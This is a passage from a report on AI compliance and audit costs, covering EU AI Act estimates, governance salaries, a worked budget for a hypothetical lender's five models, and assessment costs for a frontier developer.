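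CEPS, the think tank that led the study, replied to critics of the Act in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It objected that a policy paper had applied the 17% to all spending on AI. This objection is fair, because the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total. CEPS also objected to the policy paper's figure of up to €400,000 for a small business, but the study itself gives a first-year total of up to €401,450 for a company with no quality system.

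Newer figures have not replaced these forecasts, and the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) still builds on the original estimates. It adds that costs could be about 34% higher if companies had to comply before official technical standards were ready. That figure comes from a survey in which, judging by the percentages, no more than a few dozen companies answered the question. Real costs will be easier to measure after December 2027, when the duties begin to apply to credit and hiring systems.

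Companies that sell services repeat the old numbers as current prices. SoftwareSeni's *Budgeting for EU AI Act Compliance*, for example, gives the cost of a quality system as "€193k-€330k for setup".

### Pay and fees

Recent pay figures are easier to find, but they come from organisations with something to sell. GSDC (*AI Risk Compliance Jobs Report 2026*, 2026) and IAPP (*Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, 2025) sell professional certifications. Robert Half (*Salary Guide*) and Barclay Simpson (*2026 Data Privacy and AI Governance Salary and bonus trends*, 2026) are recruiters, who want employers to make generous offers. HR Dive reports figures from Aquent, a staffing firm.

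| Job | Where | Yearly pay before bonus | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI lead | US | $165,000–262,000, median $208,000 | GSDC |
| Model risk manager | US | $148,000–240,000, median $192,000 | GSDC |
| AI governance lawyer or compliance officer | Worldwide | Average $190,000 | IAPP |
| Data scientist | US and Canada | Median $131,935 | HR Dive |
| Internal audit manager | US | $117,000–159,750, midpoint $137,000 | Robert Half |
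| Senior IT auditor | US | $98,500–130,500, midpoint $114,750 | Robert Half |
| AI governance manager | UK | £90,000–120,000 | Barclay Simpson |
| Head of AI governance | UK | £125,000–145,000 | Barclay Simpson |

Internal auditors earn less than AI specialists in these figures, so an auditor who learns to test models may soon get a better-paid job offer. British internal auditors who changed jobs in 2025 commonly got pay rises of 15–20%, according to Barclay Simpson's *2026 Internal Audit Assurance and Controls Salary and bonus trends* (2026).

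Companies can also hire contractors by the day. British employers most often pay £500–599 a day for an internal audit contractor, according to another survey by Barclay Simpson (2026), and £450–1,500 for an AI governance contractor, depending on seniority. An audit firm that issues its own signed conclusion costs much more. The European certification bodies in the 2021 study charged about €300–400 an hour, or €2,400–3,200 for an eight-hour day.

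Published prices for AI audits and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are scarce. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, not whether its models work. The nearest guide to its cost is again the 2021 forecast, which put the cost of an outside audit of a 100-person company's quality system at €32,550–65,100, or 21 to 42 days at €1,550 a day. That estimate was based on medical devices, so a certifier's quote for a lender could be quite different.

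### A budget for a lender with five models

Suppose the imaginary lender is in the United States and has 300 employees. It uses five AI models, for scoring loan applicants, detecting fraud, collecting debts, choosing whom to advertise to and ranking job applicants. The budget rests on these assumptions:

- New staff earn the median or midpoint in the pay table, with data scientists rounded to $132,000. Taxes, benefits and bonuses add 30%.
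- The lender already has an internal audit function, and one manager there spends half their time on AI.
- An hour of other employees' time costs $75. This is a salary of $120,000 plus 30%, divided by 2,080 working hours.
- Outside specialists charge $400 an hour. The European rates from 2021 come to about $350–470 at the study's exchange rate.
- The testing team needs $30,000 a year for tools and computing.
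- Specialists work 240 hours on the co-sourced internal audit, and outside auditors work 320 hours on theirs.
- Other employees spend 200 hours a year helping the ethics officer, 400 helping the testers, 300 helping the internal auditors and 500 helping the outside auditors, who know the lender least.

The hours are guesses. Scaling AstraZeneca's 2,000 hours down by headcount would give the lender only eight, barely enough time to explain one model to an auditor.

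| | Salaries | Outside fees and tools | Staff time | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics officer alone | $208,000 × 1.3 = $270,400 | None | 200 × $75 = $15,000 | $285,400 |
| Testing team of two | ($192,000 + $132,000) × 1.3 = $421,200 | $30,000 | 400 × $75 = $30,000 | $481,200 |
| Co-sourced internal audit | $137,000 × 1.3 ÷ 2 = $89,050 | 240 × $400 = $96,000 | 300 × $75 = $22,500 | $207,550 |
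| Annual outside audit | None | 320 × $400 = $128,000 | 500 × $75 = $37,500 | $165,500 |

The next table shows the totals at the low and high ends of the pay and fee ranges, and what the lender gets for the money.

| | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics officer alone | $230,000–356,000 | Impact assessments and a record of advice, but no measurements |
| Testing team of two | $424,000–544,000 | Error rates for all five models, retests after fixes, and monitoring all year |
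| Co-sourced internal audit | $183,000–239,000 | A report to the board on whether staff followed policy, with a few repeated tests |
| Annual outside audit | $150,000–188,000 | An outsider's conclusion, probably limited assurance, based on a sample of records |

The two audits are cheap partly because they assume somebody else has tested the models. If nobody has, the lender will pay $165,500 or more to learn that the models are untested. Internal audit is also cheap because the lender already has an internal audit function. If it had to hire a full-time director at Robert Half's midpoint of $204,000, the total would rise to $383,700.

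The testing team costs the most, but its two people could probably take on a sixth or seventh model. The team costs $481,200 a year, so the $2.5 million that the student lender Earnest paid to settle with Massachusetts would fund it for about five years. That doesn't prove the team would pay for itself, because most lenders never face such a settlement.

The budget leaves out the cost of delays and security breaches. If a new credit model would add $1 million to profits over a year of 250 working days, holding it back for ten working days would cost $40,000. If giving more people access to applicants' data raised the yearly chance of a $3 million breach by one percentage point, the expected annual cost would be $30,000. Neither amount would change the order of the four options.

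Early checks can also save money. Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix during testing than during design. The estimate is for software in general, but a lender that finds a fault in its training data before building a model avoids building it twice.

### Is an ethics officer the cheap option?

An ethics officer costs about $196,000 a year less than the testing team, but still has to commission tests.

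Suppose an outside specialist spends 120 hours validating one model, and the developers spend 80 hours answering questions and supplying data. Each validation then costs:

120 × $400 + 80 × $75 = $54,000

| Models validated each year | Ethics officer plus outside tests | Testing team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $285,400 | $481,200 |
| 2 | $393,400 | $481,200 |
| 3 | $447,400 | $481,200 |
| 4 | $501,400 | $481,200 |
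| 5 | $555,400 | $481,200 |

The officer costs less than two full-time testers for up to three models a year, but more from the fourth. The lender also gets less testing with the officer. A specialist spends 120 hours on each model, while the two testers have more than 800 hours for each of the five and are still on staff when a model's accuracy begins to fall.

A company can spend less on an ethics officer by giving the role to an existing employee, as many do with the role of privacy officer. If the role takes a quarter of that person's time at the same salary, the officer and five outside validations together cost $352,600, well below the price of the testing team. But about three quarters of that total goes to testing, and the saving comes from having an officer who spends much less time on ethics.

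An ethics officer is therefore cheap for a company that has only a few models to test or mainly wants advice on which products to build. An officer who talks the lender out of a harmful product may save the whole cost of building it. For a lender that has to prove that five models work, an ethics officer is cheap only if the budget leaves out most of the testing.

### What changes for a frontier developer

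Renda and colleagues left the cost of delayed market entry out of their totals. For a frontier developer, delay could be most of the cost.

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took roughly 1,100 hours of work, which would have cost $440,000 at $400 an hour. If a developer expects a new model to bring in an extra $3 billion in its first year, each day of delay costs it about $8.2 million in revenue. At that rate, a two-hour delay costs more than the whole assessment, and a two-week delay costs about $115 million. The developer may still earn some of that money later, but it may also lose some customers to competitors permanently.

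Giving assessors access to secrets can also cost a developer more than the assessment fee. Suppose that the theft of a model's weights would cost the developer $10 billion, and that letting assessors work with the weights raises the chance of theft by one in a thousand. The expected cost is $10 million, more than twenty times the price of the assessment. Nobody has reliable figures for the loss or the added risk, and this estimate leaves out the harm that thieves could do to others with the model.

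A frontier developer therefore has little reason to choose an assessor by price. It can save far more by letting assessors start during training, so they finish before the planned release, and by having them examine the most sensitive material in a clean room. These steps matter most for model audits, which Gomez and colleagues rated the most expensive and disruptive kind.

An audit that took as much staff time as AstraZeneca's would cost $150,000 at $75 an hour, which a frontier developer could easily afford. But the hours would come largely from its safety staff, and it can't quickly hire more of them at any salary.
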